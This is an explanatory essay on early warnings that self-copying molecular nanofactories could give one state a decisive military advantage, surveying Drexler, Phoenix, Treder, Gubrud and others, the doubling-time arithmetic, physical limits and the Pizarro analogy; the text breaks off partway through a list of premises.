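# Molecular manufacturing and decisive military advantage: the early warnings and the comparison with AI

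## What is molecular manufacturing, and who warned about its military use?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making large products with programmed machines that put molecules in place. Some writers call it molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. Over the next two decades, a few writers argued that it could upset the balance of power between states, either by setting off arms races or by letting one state overpower the rest. Nobody has built a molecular factory or even the basic tool that would go inside one, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. The warnings therefore concern what would follow if the machines worked roughly as their proponents expect.

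### Chemistry by position

In ordinary chemistry, molecules move about in a liquid or gas and react where they happen to collide. A chemist can change the temperature, the ingredients or the catalyst, but usually cannot direct one molecule to one spot. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny machine would pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen place on the workpiece and hold it there until a bond formed. Altmann (2005), a physicist at the University of Dortmund, compared this process in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* to the work of ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids from the surrounding fluid into proteins. Because ribosomes work, the comparison supports the general principle. It gives less support to the actual proposal for machines that could build almost any structure, not only proteins.

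One such machine would be nearly useless on its own. Vandermolen, a US Navy lieutenant commander, called it a "fabricator" in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), an article in an American military journal, and estimated that it would take thousands of years to make something visible to the naked eye. Vandermolen described a proposed solution in which the first fabricator would build a second, those two would build two more, and so on until there were enough to do useful work together.

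Even a huge number of fabricators would make only tiny parts, which would then have to be put together. The proposed method is convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones and repeat the process until they have a finished product. Vandermolen reported that if the parts double in size at each stage, about thirty stages would lead from a few atoms to an object a metre long. Thirty doublings multiply a length by 2³⁰, or roughly a billion, and a billion nanometres make one metre. In the simplest case, where eight small cubes make one cube with sides twice as long, each stage would handle an eighth as many parts as the stage before it, so nearly all of the joining would happen at the smallest sizes.

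With molecular manufacturing, the same process would make a weapon's prototype and every later copy, so a state could move from a successful test to full production without building and equipping a new plant. Most of the expense would be in design, as it is with software. Vandermolen thought an arms producer would need only a design, power and basic materials.

### The nanotechnology that already exists

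The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to things other than molecular manufacturing. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, government and industry apply it to any material, product or device with features between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. In *Nanotechnology*, a set of lecture slides on security, Margaret Kosal (2010) of the Georgia Institute of Technology listed sunscreens, stain-free clothing, dental bonding agents, catalytic converters and longer-lasting tennis balls as products then on sale. She classed these as "structural" nanotechnology, which exploits the unusual properties of very small structures, and described molecular nanotechnology as far off or "maybe never".

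Chip makers work from the top down, using large equipment to add or remove material on a surface. Some researchers work from the bottom up, letting molecules arrange themselves; Altmann gave the example of a film of sulphur-bearing molecules that forms by itself on gold. Neither method uses a machine to place each molecule where a program specifies.

Armed forces have long paid for this ordinary nanotechnology. Altmann estimated in 2005 that between a quarter and a third of US federal spending on nanotechnology went to military research, such as work on lighter materials, smaller sensors and better batteries. Howard (2002) reported in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* that the US Army had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a five-year, $50 million contract to develop protective uniforms. Such work might improve particular weapons, but it would not give a state factories that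 could make more factories, which are what the warnings are about. Large nanotechnology budgets are therefore poor evidence of a race towards molecular manufacturing.

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy named DNA nanotechnology (building shapes from DNA strands) and scanning probe microscopy (using a fine tip to sense and sometimes move atoms) as active research areas that might help make molecular manufacturing possible. It also found that academic researchers paid little explicit attention to molecular manufacturing. Notes of a conversation between Drexler and Open Philanthropy (2015) describe much of what is now called "nanotechnology" as substantially unrelated to the original idea.

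### From free-floating assemblers to fixed factories

Drexler's early picture of molecular manufacturing resembled biology. It relied on assemblers, molecular machines that build structures by positioning reactive molecules and can build copies of themselves. Vast numbers of assemblers would float free, each carrying its own tools and controls, and would multiply before making the product.

The same picture led to the best-known fear about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The scenario became known as "gray goo" and came to dominate public discussion.

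Designers moved away from free-floating assemblers, which would each need to fit propulsion, navigation and communications into a microscopic body along with their building tools. The alternative is a nanofactory, a proposed self-contained factory, perhaps small enough to sit on a desk, in which many fixed fabricators make large products, including more nanofactories. The factory would supply power, feedstock and instructions, so the fabricators would not need most of the extra equipment. Drexler (2004) wrote in a newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. He wished that the public had from the start imagined a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

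A runaway accident is hard to imagine when the fabricators are fixed in place. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, explained why in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quoted. Gray goo would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them, digest whatever chemicals it met, and build copies of itself from the result. A nanofactory would need only the last of these abilities, and its fabricators would be inert once somebody removed them or cut the power. A determined person might still combine all five abilities on purpose. Freitas and Merkle cautioned that somebody may build a machine even if it is inefficient and unnecessary.

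The military worry survived the redesign because it was about production capacity that could grow by copying, rather than machines running out of control. Nanofactories could still build more nanofactories. Vandermolen wrote that fabricators would be "autoproductive", able to build other fabricators with a great deal of outside help, whereas a bacterium copies itself without any. This dependence is no drawback for military planners, because it leaves people in charge of what the factory makes and when it stops.

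The Center saw essentially no military value in gray goo, by comparison. In a 2004 paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, one of the Center's founders, argued that weapon systems would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment. They concluded that the dangers should be discussed as a matter of military competition and arms control. In his newspaper article, Drexler wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies amid economic and strategic rivalry.

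### The writers and their positions

Their arguments borrow some vocabulary from nuclear strategy. A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough for a state to disarm or subdue all its rivals with losses it is willing to accept. A state that could destroy an enemy's army but would lose its own cities in return does not have a decisive advantage over that enemy. Deterrence means keeping forces that could retaliate, so that a rival expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. A first strike is meant to prevent retaliation by destroying a rival's forces before the rival can use them.

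Drexler, the idea's chief advocate, wrote first. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in the same year that *Engines of Creation* was published, and the programme of the institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996) marked the tenth anniversary of both. The institute's stated purpose was to prepare society for advanced technologies, above all molecular nanotechnology. In 1991 Drexler discussed the technology's prospects and risks again in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book he wrote with Gayle Pergamit and Christine Peterson, who also co-founded the institute.

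The Foresight Institute held its fourth conference on molecular nanotechnology in Palo Alto on 9 to 11 November 1995. It was intended for chemists, physicists, materials scientists, engineers and computer scientists, according to the announcement, *1995 Nanotechnology Conference* (1995). Admiral David Jeremiah spoke on the first day, in a talk Kosal lists as "Nanotechnology and Global Security". Jeremiah had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior post in the US armed forces, and had retired from the Navy the year before. He said the military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power.

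People who repeat that sentence seldom repeat the warning about regulation from the same speech. According to *Nano-tech*, an article from Stanford University's institute for international studies, Jeremiah feared that an uninformed policymaker would restrict the technology, hold back its commercial benefits and leave those who ignored the restrictions to gain "an irrevocable advantage". He was arguing against hasty controls as much as raising an alarm. Kosal was still using the comparison with nuclear weapons on slides fifteen years later, and *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal's later report on strategic security, repeats it almost word for word at the start, crediting it to unnamed "proponents". A former vice chairman's opinion is good evidence that a senior officer took the idea seriously, but weak evidence that the forecast was right, because the sentence ranks the two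 technologies without explaining how the newer one would shift the balance.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, made a much fuller argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for the next Foresight conference in 1997. The paper grouped assemblers with "artificial general intelligence", years before that phrase became common, and argued that either could make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Gubrud wrote that no country led the race to develop assemblers, because no race had begun and "no one is even close". The paper also criticized American planners who assumed that the United States could stay on top indefinitely by keeping ahead in technology.

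Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached far more readers with an article in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. The article covered genetics and robotics as well as nanotechnology, and it helped to make gray goo widely known. States were not Joy's main worry, so the article bears only indirectly on whether one state could dominate the others. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy warned that the new technologies might put comparable destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups", which Joy called knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Sean Howard, who quoted these passages, took the same fears to arms control specialists in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*.

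Phoenix and Mike Treder, whose background was in managing technology and communications companies, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 and announced it the following month. The launch statement, *Non-profit formed to advance the safe use of nanotechnology* (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003), described the aim as a world that uses the technology widely for good purposes and limits malicious uses through "effective administration". Arms races were the Center's top concern. *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) began the group's definition of responsible nanotechnology with precautions to prevent a new arms race. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix summarized a chapter on global catastrophic risks. The summary distinguished molecular manufacturing from most other nanotechnologies and listed among its dangers a fast arms race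 ending in global war and oppressive government on a world scale. Most of the literature on this subject was in print by early 2008, when *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) reviewed which of the founding statements still held.

The literature was small, and its writers were closely connected. Jeremiah and Gubrud both prepared their remarks for conferences run by Drexler's institute, and Phoenix wrote with Drexler. Altmann, Vandermolen and Howard came from outside that circle, from physics, the Navy and arms control, but they also relied on Drexler for their account of what the machines might do. Many of these writers expected serious military consequences, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the forecasts start from Drexler's engineering proposal. The wider debate did little to test these forecasts. Kosal observed in 2010 that public discussion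 of nanotechnology rarely covered security and focused on health, the environment and privacy.

The writers disagreed about the outcome. Drexler and the Center took seriously the possibility that the first state to build such factories could dominate all the others, while Gubrud thought it more likely that several states would acquire them at about the same time and enter a rivalry less stable than the nuclear one. The dispute is now also relevant to AI, because some people treat AI as an exception among technologies partly for fear that it will concentrate power, and mature molecular manufacturing might justify the same fear.

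## How would factories that copy themselves become military power?

A government that wants to double its output of missiles usually needs years to put up buildings, order machine tools and train workers, and its suppliers have to do the same. Writers on molecular manufacturing expected doubling to take only days or hours, because a nanofactory's most useful product early in a build-up would be another nanofactory. Forecasts of one dominant power and of a contest between equals both relied on this kind of growth.

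### Capacity that doubles

In 1986 Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote at length. It would take a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. In ten hours it would make 36 copies working alone, but if every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion replicators.

Small size is the main reason to expect such speed. Drexler pointed out that an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. *The Industrial Explosion*, a more recent essay on AI and robotics from the research group Forethought, adds that small objects have more surface relative to their volume, so they can take in material faster. Bacteria can double in well under an hour, which shows that fast copying is possible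 at this scale, although they can build only copies of themselves.

If a state starts with capacity N₀ and its doubling time is T, its capacity after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), until it reaches a ceiling K.

Energy, materials or land would set the ceiling on capacity. Suppose a rival starts with the same capacity and equally good factories, but after a delay L. The rival always has the capacity the leader had L earlier, so while both sides grow, it stays behind by a constant factor of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time. Once the leader reaches its ceiling, the rival keeps doubling and, if its ceiling is the same, catches up L later.

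In the illustrative figures below, one side starts with one kilogram of factory, and that mass doubles every ten hours until it reaches about a million tonnes (30 doublings). Its rival starts three days later.

| Day | Leader's factories | Rival's factories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 147 kg | 1 kg | 147 to 1 |
| 7.5 | 262 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | 147 to 1 |
| 12.5 | 1.07 million tonnes | 7,300 tonnes | 147 to 1 |
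| 13.5 | 1.07 million tonnes | 38,500 tonnes | 28 to 1 |
| 14.5 | 1.07 million tonnes | 203,000 tonnes | 5 to 1 |
| 15.5 | 1.07 million tonnes | 1.07 million tonnes | 1 to 1 |

The length of a lead in days therefore means little without knowing the doubling time. In this example, three days is 7.2 doublings. In an industry that doubled once a year, a three-day lead would be an advantage of about half a percent. Gubrud suggested in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that advanced systems might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, in which case a one-hour delay would leave a rival behind by 16 to 1. He also expected such a race to run short of matter and energy within hours.

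The advantage is large but temporary. A leader that neither uses it nor stops its rival from building will lose it, unless the leader has access to more resources and can therefore expand production further than the rival can.

Small differences in how quickly the factories double could matter as much as the starting date. If the late rival's factories doubled every eight hours instead of ten, the rival would reach the ceiling on day 13, half a day after the leader. The leader's advantage would never exceed 147 to 1, and by day 12.5 it would be under 3 to 1. A rival could also skip the early doublings by buying or stealing factories. On day 3, 147 kilograms of them would erase the leader's advantage.

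### From factories to weapons

The leader would have to choose when to stop making factories and start making weapons. If factories can make their own mass in ten hours, a million tonnes of them could make a million tonnes of weapons in that time, roughly the weight of ten large aircraft carriers or a billion one-kilogram drones. The state would therefore get the largest arsenal by making weapons last, but it would have few new weapons for most of the build-up. A more cautious government would arm earlier and expand its factories more slowly.

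Money would limit a military build-up less than it does today. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, assumed a 10-kilogram factory that cost about $4,400, made a kilogram of goods an hour and ran half the time for ten years. It would make nearly 44 tonnes of goods, so its purchase price would add only about ten cents to each kilogram. Phoenix argued in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), a Federation of American Scientists policy article, that a second nanofactory would cost no more than anything else the first one made. If so, the expensive step would be getting the first factory.

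The weapons might also be better. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) put the tensile strength of diamond (the pull it can take before it breaks) at 90 to 225 gigapascals, compared with less than 1 for aluminium and about 1 to 6 for steel. Phoenix expected diamond-based products to weigh at most a tenth as much as conventional ones. An aircraft or missile with a lighter frame can carry more fuel, sensors or explosive.

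Each weapon could also carry a powerful computer at almost no extra cost. Phoenix estimated that a machine equal to the Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would fit inside a cubic millimetre and run on 2 watts instead of 13 million. In his policy article, he imagined a million unmanned aircraft, each able to recognize patterns and navigate on its own. Ordinary chips have since achieved part of this. A single data-centre processor drawing less than a kilowatt can now match the Earth Simulator's peak speed, so cheap onboard guidance no longer depends on molecular manufacturing.

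Gubrud expected lighter guns and self-guided bullets, but thought such advances would matter little against an enemy with enough firepower to destroy its opponent outright. On this view, the decisive change is in quantity, and better materials and computers mainly make each tonne of output more effective.

### Designing weapons before the factory exists

Design-ahead means designing the factory and its products before anyone can build them. Phoenix thought this was practical because almost everything larger than the fabricator follows ordinary mechanics, which engineers can simulate with confidence. Designers would work with "nanoblocks", standard cubes 200 nanometres wide that could each hold a simple computer or some tiny motors. They would not have to place individual atoms, much as programmers do not have to think about transistors. The design would be stored as a data file, which Phoenix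 guessed would take up about 100 gigabytes for a complete nanofactory.

A state could spend years designing weapons without producing anything a satellite could photograph. When its first factories worked, it could send them the design files. Recovering from a failed test might then take only a few hours and a corrected file. Phoenix compared the process to debugging software. Design-ahead would thus add to a leader's head start, because a rival that obtained nanofactories on the same day but had no designs would still be behind.

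Freitas and Merkle made a similar argument for starting to design the assembler itself early, because nobody is likely to build one without a design. In 2004 they thought that developing an assembler could plausibly take one to two decades.

### Phoenix's nanofactory

The ten-hour doubling time in the example is close to the figure in Phoenix's technical paper. Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, called the 84-page paper the most comprehensive examination of nanofactory architecture to that date. The proposed factory is a box a little under a metre long and wide and about 40 centimetres deep, with a mass of 9.4 kilograms without coolant. Inside, some 140 quadrillion working fabricators would each build one nanoblock per cycle. Nineteen stages of machinery would then join the blocks eight at a time to make a cube about 10.5 centimetres wide, weighing up to 4 kilograms.

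Phoenix estimated that one cycle would take three hours and draw about 200 kilowatts, roughly what 160 American homes use on average. At 4 kilograms a cycle, the factory could make its own mass in two or three cycles. It would need one more cycle to replace blocks spoiled by background radiation, so a copy would take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours.

Growing the first factory from a single fabricator would take longer. Phoenix described about sixty devices, each twice the size of the one before, and counted 250 to 300 cycles in all. The process would take a minimum of about 40 days if every design worked the first time. In his policy article, he allowed a few months for building and debugging.

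All of these times depend on the three-hour cycle, which Phoenix called "plausible, though not defensible". He started from Ralph Merkle's assembler design, which would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle had calculated that the mechanism could run ten times faster without the pressure pulses meant to control it, which gives about three hours. He also told Phoenix that a much higher speed might work, cutting the cycle to fifteen minutes. The military conclusion depends on which cycle time is right. With 28-hour cycles, a copy would take three and a half to nearly five days, and a three-day lead would give an advantage of less than 2 to 1. With fifteen-minute cycles, a copy would take an hour or less, and the leader would hit its ceiling long before a rival three days behind had started.

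The table compares the copying times in this literature, ignoring every limit except speed.

| Proposal | Time to copy itself | One kilogram to a million tonnes | Head start worth 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's 1986 replicator, quoted by Freitas and Merkle | 17 minutes | 8.3 hours | 55 minutes |
| Drexler's 1992 desktop system, described by Freitas and Merkle | 1 hour | 30 hours | 3.3 hours |
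| Advanced replicators in *Nanotechnology and International Security* | 15 minutes | 7.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Phoenix | 9 to 12 hours | 11 to 15 days | 30 to 40 hours |
| Freitas | 10 hours | 12.5 days | 33 hours |

None of these figures comes from a working machine. Phoenix assumed that the fabricator existed and designed the factory around it. Treder's announcement quoted Phoenix as saying that the fabricator would need significant research but everything else was within reach of current engineering. The fabricator's internal friction, the chemicals it would use and its working speed were unknown, and Phoenix warned readers to treat his numerical results with suspicion. His study supports the claim that a factory might follow within months if somebody built a suitable fabricator, but it gives no reason to think that such a fabricator is near or even possible.

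### What would slow a build-up

The supply of electricity would soon limit this growth. Phoenix calculated that a one-gigawatt power station, with about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could supply the energy to make around 12,000 nanofactories a day, weighing 96 tonnes in total. In the illustrative build-up, the leader's factories would reach 40 tonnes in a little over six days. They would then be using the station's whole output and could add only 96 tonnes a day. At that point, the leader would have 147 times the factory mass of a rival that had an identical station but started three days later. The ratio would fall to about 8 to 1 after another three days, and a month into the build-up the leader would be only about 14 percent ahead.

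More power stations would postpone the problem only briefly. At Phoenix's lower estimate of 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the last doubling to a million tonnes would take about 7.5 terawatts for ten hours, roughly twice the world's average electricity output.

The factories could make solar collectors, and Phoenix expected a lightweight collector to generate as much energy as was used to make it within a few days. By his figures, 7.5 terawatts would require some 30,000 square miles of desert, about the size of the Czech Republic. The power supply would also take days to double, and factories limited by power could grow no faster. If the whole system doubled every three days, a three-day lead would give only a 2-to-1 advantage.

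Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. To remove it, Phoenix proposed pumping chilled fluid containing tiny capsules of ice through each factory, at up to two litres a second. In an online exchange with him, the blogger selenite0 (2004) thought that the basic design could work but that the rapid copying could not, because a new factory is useless without its own power and cooling equipment. Phoenix had acknowledged that the cooling plant would be rather large and that he had not calculated its mass. The blogger's argument is stronger, because the doubling time that matters is that of the whole system, including whatever part takes longest to make.

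Heat would also make a build-up hard to hide. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Freitas argued that runaway replicators would give off enough heat for people to detect and stop them. Heat from a government's factories would be similarly detectable once they were drawing terawatts.

Power and cooling are part of the closure problem, which is that a system that copies itself has to supply everything the copy needs. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) discusses this problem for self-copying space probes, which would have to provide things such as precise bearings, a vacuum and reference standards for measurement. Living cells manage without these because they tolerate errors and most of their offspring fail. A military factory could not accept so many errors and failed copies, but unlike a probe, it could rely on people to bring it whatever it failed to make.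 Its growth would then depend on how fast ordinary industry could deliver the missing parts.

Phoenix told his critic, selenite0, that costs would fall at least a thousandfold once a factory could make the last one percent of its own parts. selenite0 answered that the first system to do so would be slow and uncompetitive, an "existence proof, not a transformative device". Both could be right if the thousandfold saving came only after years of improvement, which would give rivals time to catch up.

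Raw carbon is plentiful, with about a million tonnes of coal mined worldwide every hour, but the cost of turning it into molecules that a fabricator can use is unknown. Phoenix put that question off until somebody had designed the fabricator. He noted that complex, very pure chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram, but he expected the factory to use simple ones and do its own final purification. His primitive design would also work mainly in carbon and hydrogen. Most military explosives also contain nitrogen and oxygen, and no chemical process can make uranium or plutonium, so the early factories would produce airframes, motors and computers faster than warheads.

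Testing is a harder limit to estimate. In 1996 a writer named Kaehler argued that the need to test each new product would prevent any sudden jump in capability. Phoenix replied that standard blocks and quick prototypes would shorten the work. His critic objected that simulations cannot reveal problems nobody has thought of, which tend to be the worst ones in a new technology. Phoenix's own paper concedes that engineers would find it difficult to inspect a product's inner parts and could usually find design faults only by testing the whole product. A nanofactory could supply the next prototype within hours, but people would still have to fly it, find out why it crashed and guess how an enemy might defeat it. Forethought argues that during industrial growth in general, some technologies may not speed up until there is enough physical equipment for experiments. More factories would relieve that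 shortage, so testing might hold back the first weapons much more than later ones.

Armed forces also need people to choose targets, plan operations and maintain equipment, and training them takes much longer than copying a factory would. Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, limited the scale of arms production and military operations in his day. People also tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. He expected advanced AI to remove this limit by running the mines, the factories and the weapons, and thought the worst arms race might begin if such AI already existed when the first assemblers appeared.

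## Why did some writers expect one power to dominate?

The writers who expected one power to dominate argued that the first state with fast-growing factories could build and use an overwhelming force before any other state caught up. Their argument depended on this timing because other states could build such factories too.

### Drexler's leading force

Drexler wrote in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* that a state that developed assemblers first could rapidly create "a decisive military force". He called whichever organization or state succeeded first the "leading force", and expected it would probably stop others from catching up.

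Drexler expected one power to dominate partly because it could produce weapons rapidly and partly because of what those weapons could do. He thought that small machines directed by AI could infiltrate a country, take control of it and go on governing it, whereas nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't help run it. The leading power could then use its weapons without ruining what it hoped to gain.

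According to Ed Regis's 1995 book *Nano*, Drexler believed that the first nation to develop molecular manufacturing would become the dominant power, with weapons that no other country could defend against. He also believed that somebody would develop the technology whether he helped or not, so he concluded that a democracy had better develop it before an oppressive state did. Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technologies, quotes Regis's account in *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*.

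The same passage gives a reason to doubt that the lead would last. Regis wrote that the work would not need an effort like the Manhattan Project and might even be possible in a garage, given clever people, good software and luck. A small country could become the leading force, but its rivals might be able to do the same with equally modest resources.

In 1991 *Unbounding the Future* included a scenario of how such a race might look to military planners. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory and keeps the method secret. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on different principles, and the United States follows a year later with money from the Department of Defense. The great powers have all been at peace for years, and none seems particularly hostile. But the more war games their strategists play, the more ways they find for a technologically superior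 power to make a safe pre-emptive move against all its opponents, with or without killing anyone. Defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time". The scenario ends before anyone attacks, with the powers quietly arming to strike first while their diplomats negotiate.

The scenario helps explain why even friendly governments might frighten one another into an arms race, since planners have to prepare for what a rival could do as well as for what it intends. It is poor evidence that the leader would win, because the outcomes of its war games are invented. It also leaves the size of Japan's lead unclear. Japan's early molecular devices cost around a hundred dollars per molecule, and cheap mass production is still only a plan. The military argument depends on the size of the lead when someone first has factories that can copy themselves, and a year's lead in the laboratory might shrink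 to weeks, or grow, by then.

### Why a short lead might tempt the leader to strike

Phoenix thought a lead would be dangerous because it would be temporary. In his 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, he guessed that a successful development programme would have cost billions of dollars at the time but might cost only $100 million a decade later, which many companies and countries could afford. A leader would know that others would develop the technology too. Phoenix expected a pre-emptive strike to result either in the attacker dominating the world and taking draconian measures to deny everyone else the technology, or in a series of increasingly destructive wars.

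He explained the incentive more fully in *Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing*, an article for the web portal Nanotechnology Now. A war between a state with nanofactories and a conventionally armed state would probably be "rapid and decisive". An all-out war between two states with nanofactories would destroy the people and resources that both sides were trying to protect. The leading state might therefore attack before its rivals had nanofactories, even if it did not want an empire, because waiting would risk a ruinous war later.

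A little algebra shows how strong the temptation could be. Suppose a strike now would cost the leader C, a later war between equals would cost W, and the chance of that war if the leader waits is p. If the strike is sure to work, it looks better than waiting whenever

C < pW.

If the later war would be a hundred times as costly as the strike, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. But the strike might fail and start the very war that the leader feared. If the chance of that is q, the condition becomes

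C/W + q < p.

With a 20 percent chance of failure, the leader should strike only if it thinks waiting carries more than a 21 percent chance of war. Phoenix explained why a leader might attack, but he did not estimate q. He wrote that it was unclear whether a well-planned surprise attack would win quickly or with few losses, and that this might not become clear until the weapons and defences existed.

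One obvious counterexample is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Some prominent people urged it to use the monopoly while it lasted, but it did not. Phoenix's defenders could reply that the early bombs were few and that occupying the Soviet Union would have taken an enormous army. Nanofactories might remove both obstacles, but they would not remove the political and moral objections that also influenced American leaders, and Phoenix says little about those.

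Phoenix and Treder (2008) made the argument most fully in *Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk*. They described a winner-take-all situation in which the first nation or group to gain the upper hand would have every incentive to take molecular manufacturing away from everyone else. They thought it plausible that "even a few months' advantage could be decisive" if the leader had prepared its designs beforehand.

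Whether a few months' lead would be enough depends on how fast the whole industrial system could grow. Phoenix and Treder speculated that nanofactories and all their supporting equipment might double in as little as a few days. At three days per doubling, one kilogram of factory would become a million tonnes in three months. At a week per doubling, it would become only about eight tonnes. The leader would still have about 8,000 times as much machinery as a rival who was just starting, but eight tonnes would be unlikely to be enough to disarm a large country.

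Phoenix and Treder then argued that a leading state could be sure it was first. If every government accepted that the first to succeed should attack at once, a state that succeeded and had not been attacked would know it was first, because an earlier winner would already have attacked it. That certainty would not last, so the state would have reason to strike immediately.

This reasoning has a gap, because a rival that got there first might still be building its forces. Suppose factories double every ten hours and a rival started ten days ago with one kilogram. It would now have nearly 17,000 tonnes of factories and might not have attacked anyone yet. A state that took this as proof of its own lead would be attacking a far stronger enemy with its first kilogram of factories. The argument works only if any earlier rival has had time to finish arming, or if governments can detect one another's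 factories early.

Phoenix and Treder expected that the struggle, if it did not end in a terminal war, could well produce a global dictator. They judged, without calculating a probability, that there was a high chance before 2100 of either a world war with these weapons or domination by governments that possessed them. They also recognized that their reasoning could do harm, because governments that wrongly believed an arms race to be unstable might launch pointless attacks.

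Neither of them wanted anyone to win such a race. According to Treder, the second part of the Center's definition of responsible nanotechnology was preventing a monopoly by one nation, bloc or multinational company.

### Pizarro and the Incas

In *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006), Treder also used Francisco Pizarro's victory at Cajamarca, Peru, in November 1532 as a historical example of a small force with better technology defeating a great power. By his account, 169 Spaniards overwhelmed an Inca army of 80,000 in a day.

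Treder took his explanation from Jared Diamond's popular history *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and sorted the Spanish advantages into five categories: battle technology, physical fitness (the Spaniards' resistance to the diseases they carried), transport, command and control, and communications. He expected molecular manufacturing to bring huge gains in all five, so a weak country that had it might conquer the United States. A war could be long and kill billions if both sides had the technology, but if only one did, the war might end quickly and leave the winner "in total command of the world".

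Historians of the Incas tell the story of Cajamarca differently. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, argued that it was an ambush rather than a battle. Pizarro and the Inca lord Atahualpa had been exchanging messages, and the Spaniards had offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa came into the town to confirm the arrangement, bringing an unarmed bodyguard who sang praise songs and cleared the road in front of his litter. Some of his other followers carried slings, but they did not include the veterans at the core of his army, many of whom were still in camp. Pizarro had hidden horsemen in the buildings around the square. At his signal they attacked, and he seized Atahualpa.

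Covey reads the eyewitness accounts as showing that the Spaniards knew they had taken a hostage, not conquered an empire. They collected a ransom in gold and silver, executed Atahualpa, and chose another Inca prince to replace him. The conquest took much longer. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for ten months in 1536 and 1537, and the last independent Inca state did not fall until 1572.

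The Spaniards also had a lot of help. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes how a small European force exploited local alliances, disease and an Inca civil war as well as superior technology. Atahualpa's commanders had just defeated and captured his brother Huascar, the acknowledged ruler. Many communities resented paying tribute to the Incas, and in later campaigns the Spaniards' native allies far outnumbered them.

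Disease is the hardest part of the story to fit into Treder's scheme. In the usual account, smallpox spread to the Andes before Pizarro's troops arrived, and *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats this as well documented. An epidemic in about 1524 killed the emperor Huayna Capac and many of his relatives, and the struggle over the succession grew into the civil war. Kiracofe and Marr (2003) accept that there was an epidemic but blame bartonellosis, a bacterial disease found in Andean valleys. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) also questions the usual account. If the disease was smallpox, Europeans had weakened the Inca state by accident years before Pizarro attacked it, but bartonellosis would not have been a European advantage at all. A future attacker could not plan on similar luck, although it could wait for a rival to fall into civil war.

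The case still supports the narrower claims that a small, well-armed force can seize a ruler by surprise and that a divided state is easier to take over than a united one. It gives little support to the idea that better technology alone is enough. The Spaniards relied on local people as soldiers, guides and porters, and a state with nanofactories would have to find similar allies or build machines to do their work.

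The Inca case also does not show that a lead of a few months would be decisive. The Incas had no steel, guns or horses and no quick way to produce them, whereas a modern rival might already have chemists, engineers and half-finished nanofactories.

A year earlier, Treder (2005) had predicted in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that more countries might have molecular manufacturing than had nuclear weapons, unless the technology was contained. The two essays are compatible, because the conquest in the later one depends on only one side having nanofactories. But the earlier essay implies that this condition would be hard to meet for long.

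### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these writings make an argument with five premises.

1. **Growth feeds on itself.** Factories can make more factories, so capacity doubles quickly. Drexler and Phoenix supported this with calculations. Treder's Pizarro essay assumes it.
2. **Output converts into force.** The leader can turn its factories' output into weapons that work and that it can use. Phoenix defended this in the most detail, with examples such as flying guns the size of hummingbirds, each weighing well under a gram. Drexler argued for it more generally, and *Unbounding the Future* builds it into the results of the war games.
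3. **The lead outlasts the conversion.** The leader finishes arming while it is still well ahead. Phoenix and Treder defended this in 2008 with their estimate of a few months. Drexler mostly assumed it, and Treder's 2006 essay makes it a condition.
4. **Rivals can neither deter the leader nor copy its factories in time.** In 2008 Phoenix and Treder gave reasons to expect deterrence to fail. *Unbounding the Future* asserts that defences would come too late, and Treder asserted in 2006 that no country without the technology could resist one that had it.
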